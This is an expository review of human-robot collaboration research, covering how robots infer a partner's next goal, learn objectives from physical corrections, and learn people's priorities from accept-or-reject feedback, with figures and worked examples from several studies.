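When a person and a robot can both see a shared task list, the robot only has to infer which task the person will do next. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) used this simple situation to test directly whether adapting helps, comparing a robot that kept to its plan with robots that adapted to their partner.

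Each online participant controlled a cartoon figure that moved around a flat area at the same speed as a virtual robot. Five or six circles marked the tasks. Either partner could complete an ordinary task by reaching it, but a joint task needed both of them, so whoever arrived first had to wait. The partners had to finish all the tasks as quickly as possible and could not communicate.

### Inferring, reallocating and moving

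At the start, the robot calculates which tasks each partner should do, and in what order, to finish in the least time. It then starts its own share and assumes that the person will do the rest in the planned order. But the person has not seen the plan and often does something else.

The predictive robot tries to detect this from the person's movement. At every time step it applies Bayes' rule to each task that is left:

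P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(latest position | goal, previous position) × P(goal | path up to the previous position)

The first term on the right comes from noisy rationality. A step towards a task is more likely if that task is the goal, and β sets how much more likely. The robot takes the most probable task as the person's goal. If this conflicts with its plan, it puts that task first on the person's list, reassigns the remaining tasks and changes course if necessary. It repeats this process each time the person moves a little further.

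Early in a movement the robot can easily be wrong. Suppose each step towards task A doubles the odds of A against B, and each step towards B halves them. Someone who wants A swings wide and first takes two steps towards B. A robot that began with even odds now favours B by 4 to 1. Two steps towards A bring the odds back to even, and two more bring them to 4 to 1 for A. Liu and colleagues wanted such errors to occur, so they made the person's figure travel along a curve that began off to one side.

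### Half a second and a clear preference

Each participant worked with three robots. The fixed robot followed its part of the original plan and changed it only when it had to, for example when the two partners were waiting at different joint tasks. The reactive robot replanned whenever the person reached a task, and the predictive robot replanned while the person was still on the way. The predictive robot inferred the person's goal from their movement for half the participants, and for the other half it was an "oracle" that received the person's choice as soon as they clicked on a task.

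The researchers recruited 234 people and analysed 196, after excluding those who failed attention checks and a few affected by a technical error. Each participant completed 45 trials (15 layouts with each of the three robots) and earned a small bonus for speed.

| | Fixed | Reactive | Predictive, from movement | Predictive, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per trial, compared with the reactive robot | 0.52 s slower | – | 0.47 s faster | 0.69 s faster |
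| Person and robot went for the same task | 18.1% | 14.6% | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| Rating on a seven-point scale, compared with the reactive robot | 0.72 lower | – | 0.91 higher | 1.44 higher |

The robot that relied on movement was wrong about the person's goal about 27% of the time, and 41% of the time on the hardest layout. It still beat the reactive robot on every measure. The ratings combined questions about fluency, trust, capability, the robot's contribution and how well it perceived the person's goals. Every nine trials, participants also said which robot they liked best, and their preference for the predictive one grew with experience. So people noticed the difference in behaviour, even though it saved them only about half a second at a time.

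The oracle also shows what a robot could do if people could tell it their next goal without spending any time or effort. It did better than the robot that inferred goals, by 0.34 seconds per trial and 0.36 rating points. But announcing several choices in every trial would take most people longer than the 0.34 seconds saved, so inference is probably faster in a task this quick. Where each step lasts a minute, saying a word or pressing a button would add relatively little time.

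### Why wrong predictions still helped

A robot's mistake about which task the person wants does harm only if it leads the robot to take the wrong action. Suppose two tasks lie side by side near the person and a third lies next to the robot. The robot should take the third whichever of the other two the person wants, so confusing those two does no harm. *Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2022) describes a method that relies on this. Its robot reaches for the object farthest from anything the person may still be reaching for, and can start before it has identified which object the person wants.

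Some mistakes may have led the robot to complete more tasks. Over the whole experiment, the goal-inferring robot completed 4.0 more of the 39 ordinary tasks than the reactive robot, while the oracle completed only 2.3 more. Liu and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring robot sometimes misjudged the person's goal and so took a different task, but they did not test this.

They also point out that the errors didn't last. The robot assumed that after the current task the person would follow the best possible plan, which is unrealistic, but it replanned as soon as the person did something else. This works when mistakes are easy to undo, as when a figure on a screen sets off in the wrong direction and can turn round. Replanning would not help the kitchen robot if it had already puréed an ingredient by mistake.

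### What the experiment leaves out

Both partners knew the final aim was to finish the list quickly, so the robot inferred only the person's next goal. It learned nothing about how the person wanted the work done or what they would give up for speed. Participants clicked on a task and the program drew their path, so nobody hesitated or changed their mind halfway.

The time savings were small and may not be typical. The researchers generated layouts at random and kept those on which they expected the reactive and predictive robots to perform very differently. Some of these layouts favoured the reactive robot and others the predictive one. The clock also stopped while participants chose their next task.

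The comparison puts the fixed robot at an important disadvantage because participants could not see its plan. The plan was the fastest available, so a participant who had seen and followed it would have finished as quickly as possible. Liu and colleagues concede that adaptation may not help where people schedule and allocate the work ahead of time, as in manufacturing, and they cite the finding that workers there prefer a robot that takes the lead.

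### Prediction with physical robots

Experiments with real robots support only part of the result. Prediction has often reduced waiting and interruptions, but it showed no advantage over a sensible default in the physical experiment most similar to Liu and colleagues' study.

*Fluency in Dynamic Human-Robot Teaming with Intention Prediction* (Höllerich, 2025) reports an experiment in which 24 people repeatedly built and dismantled a toy-block structure with a robot arm. The adaptive robot learned each person's habits during the session, predicted what they would do next and chose the action they were least likely to take. The fixed robot built from the person's right to their left and favored blocks near its own base. This rule was based on the assumption that most people start on the left and pick up whatever is close to them. Participants rated the two robots about equally fluent.

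A third robot used the same predictions to do whatever the person was about to do. It scored 0.6 points lower than the fixed robot on a five-point scale, and all but three participants ranked it as the least fluent. The predictions were informative, since a robot could use them to get in the way, but they didn't improve on a rule that already kept the two partners apart.

Höllerich gives several reasons. A later analysis found that the system identified the next action correctly in 55% of cases, and it probably did worse during the sessions, when it had less data and was still learning. Some participants found its behaviour random because it changed during the first few rounds. The action a person is least likely to take is not always the most helpful one for the robot to take. Some people reached for distant blocks to speed up the work. The robot inferred that they preferred those blocks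 and left them for those people from then on.

Differences in design make the two studies' results less contradictory than they appear. Höllerich's fixed robot kept track of finished steps and replanned when the person took its block, so it was closer to Liu and colleagues' reactive robot than to their fixed one. Höllerich's participants also wore a headset that displayed the robot's next move, and may have used it to avoid conflicts themselves. Höllerich's adaptive robot based its predictions on the order of earlier steps, while Liu and colleagues' robot based them on a movement already under way, which is easier.

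Prediction did better when the robot used it to decide when to help. *PACE* (De Lazzari and Terreran, 2025) reports shorter waits and more fluent teamwork in a study with 12 participants. *Real-time human progress estimation with online dynamic time warping for collaborative robotics* describes the system in more detail. A person assembles an IKEA chair while a robot arm sorts cubes nearby. The person needs the robot's help three times, once to carry a side of the chair and twice to hand over a tool. The robot compares the person's hand movements with a recording of the same step to estimate how much of the step is done, then decides whether to sort another cube or get ready to help.

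| System | Person's total wait | Robot's total wait |
|---|---|---|
| Person presses a button for help | 37.4 s | 0 s |
| Robot uses timing learned from earlier users | 3.9 s | 16.7 s |
| Robot also tracks this person's progress | 4.3 s | 5.9 s |

Almost all of the time the person saved came from timing the robot's actions by how long people usually take. Tracking the individual mainly saved the robot's time, although participants also rated that version more fluent and more satisfying. The button was at a disadvantage because people pressed it only after finishing a step, when the robot still had to finish its current move and prepare for about ten seconds. Pressing it earlier would have shortened the wait. The order of the steps never varied, so the robot had to predict only the timing.

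Prediction can also make a job slower. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025), ten people joined electrical connectors with a robot arm. The person lined up the parts in any order, and the robot tracked the person's wrist to work out which pair to push together. The job took 167 seconds on average, compared with 64 seconds when people guided the arm by hand throughout. But guiding the arm took more than three times as much physical energy, and participants rated the tracking robot higher for satisfaction and adaptability.

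The same study shows why a robot should be able to correct a wrong guess. When a hand passed close to the arm, the robot sometimes inferred that the person wanted to guide it and moved towards them, which one participant described as unsafe. Huang and colleagues added a second check that tested whether the hand kept approaching and sent the robot back to work if it did not. In trials with at least one such error, the check reduced the average time from 202 to 178 seconds and more than halved the energy people used.

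To avoid collisions, a robot needs to know only where the person's body will be. Basei, Lamon and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Motion Planning for Human-Robot Cooperation*, compared a planner that used the person's current position with one that also predicted their movement over the next second. In five-minute sessions with ten people, the average number of completed tasks rose from 12.7 to 15.5 with prediction, and the robot had to stop and replan about half as often. These results are preliminary, but they fit the idea that a rough, very short forecast can be enough.

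*Visual Proactivity* (Bo, Bejarano and colleagues, 2026) found more mixed opinions of predictive robots than the online study did. Thirty people walked to one of four places to hand something to a mobile robot. They thought a robot that headed for their predicted position contributed more, and timed its actions better, than one that followed their current position. But on half of the 14 questions about the quality of the interaction, their ratings of the robots did not differ significantly.

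Even accurate anticipation does not guarantee speed. *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 18 people built a coloured tower from memory, with some of the bricks out of reach. An operator secretly controlled the robot, so its help did not depend on software recognising what participants were doing. Unprompted help was no faster than help on request, and both were slower than working alone, because people waited for the robot instead of fetching the bricks themselves. Two thirds still preferred the unprompted help, which they found less effort. Most of the others preferred to ask for help, saying it gave them more control.

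## A robot arm that people correct by hand

The robot with the shared task list had to infer only which task the person would do next. An arm that carries someone's coffee also has to carry it the way they like. If it doesn't, the person can take hold of the arm and move it.

Under impedance control, this achieves very little. The arm's motors imitate a spring and a damper that tie the arm to its planned path:

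force = stiffness × (planned position − actual position) + damping × (planned speed − actual speed)

Pressing the mug down towards the table stretches the spring but doesn't change the planned path, so a person would have to hold the mug down for the whole trip to keep it low.

The simplest fix is for the arm to keep the change that each push makes to its path. Losey and colleagues tried this in a simulation where the person wanted the arm to keep the coffee away from a laptop. Each push corrected only the nearby part of the path, so the person had to keep pushing. An arm that revised its objective instead avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections.

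### From a push to a new weight

Someone who pushes a robot arm presumably thinks the result will be better than what the arm had planned, and Losey and colleagues build their method on this assumption. Ideally, the arm would keep a probability for every possible set of feature weights and plan for how future pushes might change those probabilities. That takes far too long when somebody is already holding the arm, so their arm keeps a single best estimate of the weights and plans as though nobody will push it again. In a simple simulation where the researchers could also run a fuller calculation, these shortcuts increased the shortfall from the ideal only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.62 on a normalised scale.

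When a person pushes, the arm goes through four steps:

1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push. The two ends stay fixed and the points near the push move along with it, which gives a smooth curve. The arm takes this curve as the path the person wants.
2. It adds up each feature along the planned path and along the corrected one.
3. It changes each weight by the difference: new weight = old weight + learning rate × (feature on corrected path − feature on planned path).
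4. It plans a new path with the new weights, and the spring now pulls towards that path.

The rule in the third step is a compromise. The arm looks for weights that make the corrected path score well above the planned one, but it pays a penalty for moving far from its previous estimate. For a single feature, it maximises

w × d − (w − w₀)² / (2α)

where d is the change that the push made in the feature, w₀ is the old weight and α is the learning rate. The slope of this expression is zero at w = w₀ + αd, which is the rule.

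Suppose the arm scores "closeness to the table" from 0 to 1, and its planned path scores 0.2. A push raises the score to 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight on closeness rises by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the new path is still too high, the person keeps pushing and the weight keeps rising until they are satisfied and let go.

Because the push changes a weight and not just a path, the lesson carries over. An arm that has learned to stay low over one table will also stay low over the next. (The model assumes that the person wants the same thing throughout the task.)

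In the fourth step, the arm does not plan its new path from wherever the person is holding it. Losey and colleagues decided against this because the spring would then never stretch and the arm would offer no resistance. People use that resistance to feel where the arm is trying to go and whether they need to push again.

### Lessons nobody meant to give

It is hard to push a seven-jointed arm in exactly one direction. Suppose the person in the example also pulls the mug slightly towards their body while pressing it down. The score for "closeness to the person" rises from 0.3 to 0.5, so the same rule adds 0.1 to that weight. The arm now comes closer than the person likes, so they have to push it away, and this second push may change another weight by mistake.

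To fix this, Losey and colleagues have the robot update only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. In the example, closeness to the table changed by 0.4 and closeness to the person by 0.2, so the robot updates only the table weight. Someone who wants to correct both can push twice. The researchers tested this on a simulated person who tended to pull the arm inwards by accident. That person had to correct the arm during an average of 5.24 time steps when the robot updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one. With a simulated person who made no mistakes, the two methods did equally well.

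The remedy works only if the accidental change is smaller than the intended one. If the pull had raised closeness to the person from 0.3 to 0.8, the arm would have learned only from the accidental change and ignored the intended correction about the table.

Sometimes a correction has a side effect that the person can't avoid. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that carries a bag of groceries between two arms towards a wet patch on the table. The person can hold only one arm at a time. Pushing that arm away from the wet patch moves it closer to the other arm and squeezes the bag, so the person then has to adjust the second arm. A robot that interprets the first push separately from the second will conclude that the person wants the bag squeezed.

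Li and colleagues' robot judges the pushes as a series. For each candidate objective, it adds up how good the path was after every push, counting recent pushes more heavily, and subtracts the effort the person spent. It then compares this total with the best total possible for that objective in the same number of pushes. Finding the best total is slow, so the robot calculates it beforehand for a range of objectives. In an online navigation task and with real robot arms, this method did better than both treating each push separately and looking only at the final path.

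### Two experiments with a real arm

Losey and colleagues first compared a learning arm with a non-learning one that used ordinary impedance control. Ten people at Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, worked with both. The arm carried a cup and made a different mistake in each of three tasks: it tilted the cup, carried it too high or passed over a laptop. The researchers showed participants the desired path and asked them to make the arm follow it with as little pushing as possible. Each trip took 15 seconds, and participants attempted every task twice with each arm.

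People spent significantly less force and less time correcting the learning arm, and it kept closer to the desired behaviour. Their ratings, on a seven-point scale where higher is always better, were:

| | Fixed arm | Learning arm |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Response to corrections was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
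| Response to corrections was not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The first three differences are very large for an experiment with ten people, which is unsurprising because the fixed arm started with a wrong objective and couldn't change it. The experiment is good evidence that learning from pushes works better than keeping a bad setting, but it doesn't show that learning works better than a good default, which people would rarely need to correct. Only one weight was unknown in each task, so a dial marked "height" might also have worked, though nobody tested one.

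The last two rows support the argument less well. Losey and colleagues had expected people to find the learning arm more predictable, but neither difference was significant. One participant said that after a hard enough push the arm would sometimes "fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. People can get used to a fixed arm because it is wrong in the same way every time, whereas a learning arm changes its weights out of sight and then replans the whole trip, so a push at one point can alter its movement somewhere else. Predictability matters to someone whose hands are next to a moving machine. Ten people are too few to show that the two arms were equally predictable, but the learning arm's better understanding of what people wanted didn't make its reactions much easier to foresee.

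A second experiment, with 12 people, compared updating every weight with updating one at a time. The arm's objective now had three features: the length of the path, the cup's height and the cup's angle. In one task only the height was wrong, and in the other both the height and the angle were. The researchers told participants which method the arm was using and how that method worked, but not how to teach the arm.

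When both features were wrong, updating one at a time was clearly better and left the arm with more accurate settings for each. When only the height was wrong, updating one at a time protected the angle, which was already right, but left the height less accurate than updating everything at once did. Perhaps some pushes meant to correct the height changed the angle more, so the arm learned nothing about height from them.

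In both tasks, one-at-a-time learning led to fewer changes in the wrong direction. Participants also thought that the arm that learned this way was better at understanding what they meant and that they had less to undo. However, they didn't feel significantly more successful at teaching it, and correcting it took about as much force and time. There was also no overall difference in how well the arm carried the cup while they were correcting it. The benefit was in what the arm had learned by the end, so it would probably matter most on later trips.

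### A concern the robot has no feature for

So far the arm has had the right list of features. Losey and colleagues leave that list to the designer or the user, and their experiments needed no more than three features. A home or workshop would need many more. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) reviewed over 100 papers on how robots represent their tasks and concluded that nobody can realistically specify in advance every feature that may matter to a person. This is the most serious objection to learning from pushes, because the arm can learn how much a feature matters only if it measures that feature.

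An arm that lacks the feature behind a person's correction still learns from it, but it learns something else. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes an arm away because it is too close to them. The arm has no feature for distance from people, but it has one for distance from the table, which the push also changes, so it learns to move closer to the table. Keeping a probability for every objective the arm can represent wouldn't prevent this, just as it wouldn't help a kitchen robot that knows only soup and salad to infer stew.

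Their solution is to check whether the push makes sense as an attempt to change a feature the arm knows about. People don't like wasted effort, so someone who wants the arm lower will push more or less straight down. The arm therefore works out the smallest push that would have produced the same change in the feature, and compares it with the push it felt:

β = constant / (actual push² − smallest sufficient push²)

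This is the β of noisy rationality, except that the arm estimates it anew for each push. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 newtons straight down would lower the arm by the observed amount. Someone who wants the mug lower pushes with 5.5 newtons at a slight angle, and the difference between the squares of the two forces is 5.25. Someone who wants the mug away from their body pushes with 13 newtons, mostly sideways, and this happens to include the same 5 newtons downwards. The difference is now 144, so β is about 27 times lower, which means that wanting a lower mug is a poor explanation for the second push.

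Bobu and colleagues wanted to find out how low β has to be to suggest that a push concerns a feature missing from the arm's software. They recorded pushes from 12 people whom they had asked to correct a particular thing, and then removed some of the features from the software. The arm can use these recordings to estimate the probability that a new push concerns a feature in its software, and it reduces its update in proportion. If that probability were 10%, the push in the earlier example would add only 0.02 to the weight on closeness to the table, instead of 0.2.

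Another 12 people then tried the method. In half of the tasks, the arm lacked the feature that participants were trying to correct. In those tasks, the cautious arm ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned from every push (p = 0.001). When the arm had the feature, caution made no detectable difference. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the cautious arm, but didn't rate it significantly higher for understanding them or for completing the task. This is unsurprising, because the method only stops the arm from learning the wrong thing, and a person who wants more distance still has to push every time.

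The check can also fail. In a further test for *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) asked 12 people to guide the arm by hand so that it kept a cup of coffee away from their bodies. The software had a feature for distance from a laptop but none for distance from people. Some participants guided the arm along routes that also happened to avoid the laptop, and from one such route the software inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. With this wrong objective, the arm might still behave correctly until somebody moved the laptop.

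The opposite error occurred when the arm had the right feature. Asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, which looks natural. But the software added up the cup's height over the whole route, so by its measure they should have lowered it to the table at once. A single demonstration therefore looked like poor evidence for any objective, though all 12 together pointed to the right one. Low confidence may thus mean either that a feature is missing or that the robot's model of how people move is wrong, and Bobu and colleagues say their method cannot tell which. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof suggests why this is hard, since behaviour alone is not enough to separate what people want from how they go about getting it.

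A longer list of features would make such gaps rarer but harder to detect. With enough features, some combination will fit almost any push, so the robot would need many varied corrections before it could tell that no single objective explains them all.

### Teaching the missing feature

When a robot detects that it may lack a feature, somebody has to supply one. In their 2024 review, Bobu and colleagues argue that bringing a robot's representation closer to the person's own always takes more human effort, and that designers can only choose where that effort goes. Designers and users can build up the list of features by hand, or they can let a neural network find its own. The second option requires them to provide a lot of varied data, because otherwise the network will learn coincidental patterns.

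One way to extend the list is to teach the robot the new feature separately, before using it in any task. The person moves the arm from where the problem is worst to where it is gone, for example from directly above the laptop out to one side. After a few such movements, a neural network learns a score that falls steadily along each of them, and the robot can then weight this score like any other feature.

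Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that these movements are ambiguous too. Dragging an arm away from a laptop also takes it away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Moving the arm also can't show how two other objects should be placed relative to each other, such as keeping a cup away from the laptop when both are on the table. Ngui and colleagues propose that the robot repeat the same motion while the person rearranges a virtual copy of the scene until the motion is acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, any change in whether it is acceptable must come from the object the person moved.

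The researchers tested this with a cup next to the laptop. When they taught by moving the arm, none of their models learned that the laptop, not the cup, was the problem. When they moved the laptop instead, one model learned this well, while two others learned to avoid too wide an area. The researchers produced all the teaching data themselves, so it is still unknown whether ordinary users would find it natural to move objects instead of the arm.

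A robot can also ask for help. In Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot looks for features that people's demonstrations have barely covered, perhaps because they were tiring or awkward to show. It describes in ordinary language what it is unsure about and asks for a demonstration. In simulation and in a user study with a real arm, it recovered the intended reward function significantly better than a robot that asked at random or one that waited to be shown. This works well for neglected features, but it is less clear how a robot could ask about a feature it does not represent at all.

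Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, do without the list. Their example is a factory worker who wants an arm to attach chair legs but can't program it. The worker can guide the arm through the whole job, correct one part of its movement or rank several of its attempts. A neural network learns from all three to score the robot's movements. It compares what the person did with slightly altered versions of the same movement, on the assumption that the person's version is better.

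In a user study, participants preferred this arm to ones that learned by imitation, and its movements matched the intended tasks more closely. But the assumption looks risky. If someone accidentally tilts the cup while pressing it down, the network has no obvious way to distinguish the tilt from the intended improvement. Large robot models that work directly from camera images also need no list of features, though they still have to be adapted to each user.

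### Evidence from before the push

In most of these methods, the robot starts learning from a correction when the person touches the arm. By then, the person has usually been watching for some time and at some point decided that the arm had gone wrong. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, November 2026) also uses this earlier period. It analyses 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up objects and put them down.

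The method turns each correction into many comparisons. Each point on the corrected path should score higher than the matching point on the path the arm would have taken. The arm's behaviour was presumably getting worse before the person stepped in, so each moment leading up to the correction should score lower than the one before it. A neural network learns scores that fit these comparisons.

How people corrected the arm was especially informative about where they wanted the object to go, while the run-up to a correction was better for predicting when they would step in. In one set of tests, a model trained on the run-up was off by about 0.9 seconds on average, compared with about 1.2 seconds for a model trained on the corrections. A model trained on both kinds of evidence predicted both the goal and the timing well, including for people whose corrections were not in its training data. The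 timing was also informative about the goal, and the combined model did not predict the goal significantly better than the model trained on the run-up alone.

A forecast like this could let an arm slow down or ask a question before anyone has to grab it, which might also make the arm less surprising to work with. Wang has not yet used the scores to control a robot; the study used recorded corrections. The scores also depend on a list of features that the researchers chose, such as progress towards the goal and how clearly the arm's movement shows where it is heading. If a person stepped in because the arm was about to drip coffee on their papers, the software would have to attribute the correction to something on that list.

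## Two search missions with different priorities

People who push a robot arm show it roughly what they want instead, but often a person can only accept or reject what a machine proposes, and a rejection reveals little about what would have been better. Two experiments tested whether machines can use such answers to learn how someone weighs competing aims. In the first, the researchers assigned each participant a set of priorities to check how accurately the robots inferred those priorities. In the second, participants followed their own priorities, and the researchers measured whether having the machine adopt them helped.

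### Three scouts and a commander

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes an online game in which three simulated robot scouts must find a safe path from one corner of a 20-by-20-tile map to the opposite corner. They can see what a tile holds only when they are close to it. Along the way they have four aims: saving time, investigating suspicious devices that may be bombs, exploring the map, and collecting resources (gold bricks). These aims conflict, since a detour to a gold brick takes time.

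The participant plays the commander, who can't see the terrain directly or steer the scouts. A panel on the commander's screen shows the weights of the four aims as percentages that add up to 100%. The scouts can't see this panel. Yuan and colleagues used seven sets of weights. Four had one dominant aim, two had a pair of equally important aims, and one valued everything except resources.

In each round, every scout proposes a route, and the commander accepts or rejects it. The scouts then update their estimate of the weights. A scout whose route was accepted follows it as far as the terrain allows, while a scout whose route was rejected makes a new plan. Each scout may propose only once per round, because otherwise the commander could in effect steer the scouts by rejecting routes until a good one came up.

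The scouts always propose the route that is best on their current estimate, so their proposals give the commander some idea of what they have learned. For example, if all three routes avoid the suspicious devices on a mission where bombs matter most, the commander can see that the scouts have learned something wrong. The scouts could learn fastest by proposing the routes whose acceptance they were least sure of, but Yuan and colleagues decided against this because a robot that keeps proposing things it is unsure about looks unreliable.

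### How a yes or a no changes the weights

The scouts begin with a weight of 25% on each aim. For every proposal, they compare the mission's probable outcome with and without that route. They assume the commander is noisily rational, so the more a route improves the mission by the commander's weights, the more likely the commander is to accept it.

Like the robot arm, they keep a single best estimate of the weights, which they change after each answer:

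new weights = old weights + learning rate × β × (outcome the commander chose − outcome the scouts expected)

The expected outcome is the average of the two possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the scouts thought each answer was. The scouts then adjust the weights so that none is negative and the total is still 100%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detour to a suspicious device would raise the mission's bomb score by 0.4 and lower its time score by 0.4. At equal weights these cancel out, so the scouts assign a 50% probability to a yes. With β = 10 and a learning rate of 0.05, a yes moves the weight on bombs from 25% to 35% and the weight on time from 25% to 15%. If a scout then proposes a second detour with the same trade-off, the scouts assign a 69% probability to a yes. Another yes would shift each weight by only 6 more points, but a no would shift each back by 14, because the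 scouts learn more from answers they didn't predict.

The scouts also allow for pedagogic feedback. Three proposals can receive eight combinations of answers, and the scouts assume the commander tends to choose the one that will bring their estimate closest to the truth. They compare the answers they received with the other possible combinations and adjust their estimate further in the direction this suggests. Milli and Dragan found no benefit from a similar assumption when they tested it on real people's demonstrations. Every participant in the scout experiment worked with the same kind of scout, so the results can't show whether the assumption helped the scouts.

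### What the explanations changed

Yuan and colleagues varied only what the scouts told the commander. One group saw each proposed route with only a basic description. A second group also got a brief explanation of the route's benefits, for example that it ranked in the top 1% of the considered routes for saving time. The third group got a full explanation, which added what the scouts would give up, such as exploration and resources, and how their estimate of the weights was changing. Participants rated each round of communication, and the software used the ratings to choose the form of later explanations.

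The participants were psychology students in California. The analysis covers 135 of them, 45 in each group.

| | Proposals only | Brief explanations | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between the scouts' estimate and the true weights | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| When the commander's picture of the scouts' weights settled | No improvement | 75% of the way through | 50% of the way through |
| Average number of rounds | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
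| Average playing time | 20.8 min | 22.5 min | 32.3 min |

The match is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the scouts put the four aims in the right order, −1 if they reverse the order, and about 0 if they guess. If no aims are tied, a correlation of 0.2 means that the scouts put 60% of the six pairs of aims in the right order, and 0.5 means 75%. Guessing would give 50%.

The scouts' estimates settled about a quarter of the way through the game, after roughly four rounds and a dozen answers. They were still only partly right at that point, and the remaining twelve rounds did little to improve them. The measure is also lenient, because it ignores the size of the weights. Scouts that put 40% on the most important aim get the same score as scouts that put 70% on it, provided the order is the same.

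All the scouts learned in the same way, so the difference between the groups must have come from the commanders' answers. Without an explanation, a commander may not know whether a scout is heading for a bomb or for the gold behind it. If the commander accepts the route for the sake of the gold, the scouts may put more weight on bombs. One sentence about the route's purpose made the answers more informative, and the full explanations brought no significant further gain. Yuan and colleagues suggest that participants were too busy with the map and three sets of messages to use the extra detail, or that choosing among eight answers doesn't require much understanding.

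The full explanations did help people understand the scouts. Every second round, participants used four sliders to guess the scouts' weights. By the second half of the game, the group with full explanations was significantly more accurate than the other two. The group that saw only proposals did not improve, even after watching the scouts for about 15 rounds. It is evidently hard for people to infer a robot's priorities from its behaviour, as it is for a robot to infer theirs.

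Trust did not differ significantly among the three groups, either in how confident participants were in the scouts or in how much harm they expected from them. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so participants may have trusted them regardless of what the scouts explained.

The researchers removed 13 people because their alignment results were unusually high or low, and seven of the 13 came from the group with full explanations. Removing people based on their results makes the remaining results look more consistent than they were. This probably doesn't explain the differences between the groups, which are large, but it makes the exact correlations less certain.

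The experiment is good evidence that explaining a proposal improves what a robot learns from the answer, but it doesn't show that learning improves the mission. No group worked with scouts that didn't learn, and Yuan and colleagues left the effect on task performance to future work. The commanders also couldn't tell the scouts the weights, although these were on their screens and they could have entered the four percentages with the sliders in a few seconds. The researchers ruled this out because real priorities can be too varied to program in advance and hard to translate into a machine's terms. That is often true outside the laboratory, but in this game a plain instruction would have given the scouts a perfect estimate before the first round.

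### An adviser with its own priorities

Bhat and Shi's experiments provide the comparison missing from the scout game. Each participant plays a soldier who searches 40 sites in turn. Before each search, a drone reports the chance that a gunman is inside, and an adviser, which participants know as an "intelligent agent", recommends whether to send in an armoured robot first. The robot takes about 15 seconds to arrive, but a soldier who meets a gunman without it loses 5 points of health. Participants have 25 minutes, and sending the robot to every site would take ten of them.

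The adviser scores each choice with a single unknown weight:

reward = −(w × health lost) − ((1 − w) × time lost)

When it estimates w from the participant's choices, it allows for the fact that people may follow advice simply because they trust the adviser:

P(accept) = trust + (1 − trust) × P(person would have chosen this anyway)

Suppose the adviser recommends sending the robot first. Without advice, a cautious person would do this 80% of the time and a bold person 20% of the time. If they have no trust in the adviser, an acceptance quadruples the odds that the person is cautious. If their trust is 0.7, the cautious person accepts 94% of the time and the bold person 76%, so an acceptance multiplies those odds by only 1.24. A rejection still quadruples the odds that the person is bold. An adviser that people trust therefore learns little when they agree with it and has to learn mostly from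 the times they overrule it.

Bhat and Shi compared three strategies. The non-learner assumes the participant's weights are the same as its own. The non-adaptive learner estimates the participant's weights and uses them to predict how the participant will react and how much they trust it, but still bases its recommendations on its own weights. The adaptive learner estimates the participant's weights and adopts them as its own. The second strategy is a useful control because it separates understanding a person's priorities from acting on them. Every participant completed one mission with each strategy, in varying order and without knowing which one was in use.

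### A good prior and a poor one

The researchers ran the comparison twice, first with an informed prior based on earlier participants and then with a uniform prior, which treats every value of w between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

| | Non-learner | Learns the weights but keeps its own | Learns and adopts the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Informed prior (30 people)** | | | |
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
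| Choices that matched the advice, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Willingness to rely on the adviser, on a seven-point scale | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Uninformed prior (24 people)** | | | |
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Choices that matched the advice, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Willingness to rely on the adviser, on a seven-point scale | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
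| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the uninformed prior, adopting the participant's weights made a large difference. Trust, agreement and willingness to rely on the adviser rose significantly, and participants reported less frustration. Learning the weights without adopting them had almost no effect, so participants responded to what the adviser recommended rather than to how accurately it had learned their weights.

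With the informed prior, adapting brought no gain and may have been a slight drawback. People were less willing to rely on the adaptive adviser than on the non-learner, but this was the only significant difference among seven measures and could be a fluke. Bhat and Shi suggest that even small adjustments made the adaptive adviser seem less predictable, though they didn't measure predictability. Their explanation would fit the finding that people could not foresee a learning arm's reactions any better than a fixed arm's.

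### When a default is good enough

These results give some support to using a good default. The non-learner with the informed prior earned more trust than the adaptive adviser that started from scratch (0.73 against 0.65), and people were more willing to rely on it (4.34 against 3.58). The two experiments had different participants, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a designer who could use either an informed prior or a learning algorithm, but not both, would have no reason to choose the algorithm based on these figures.

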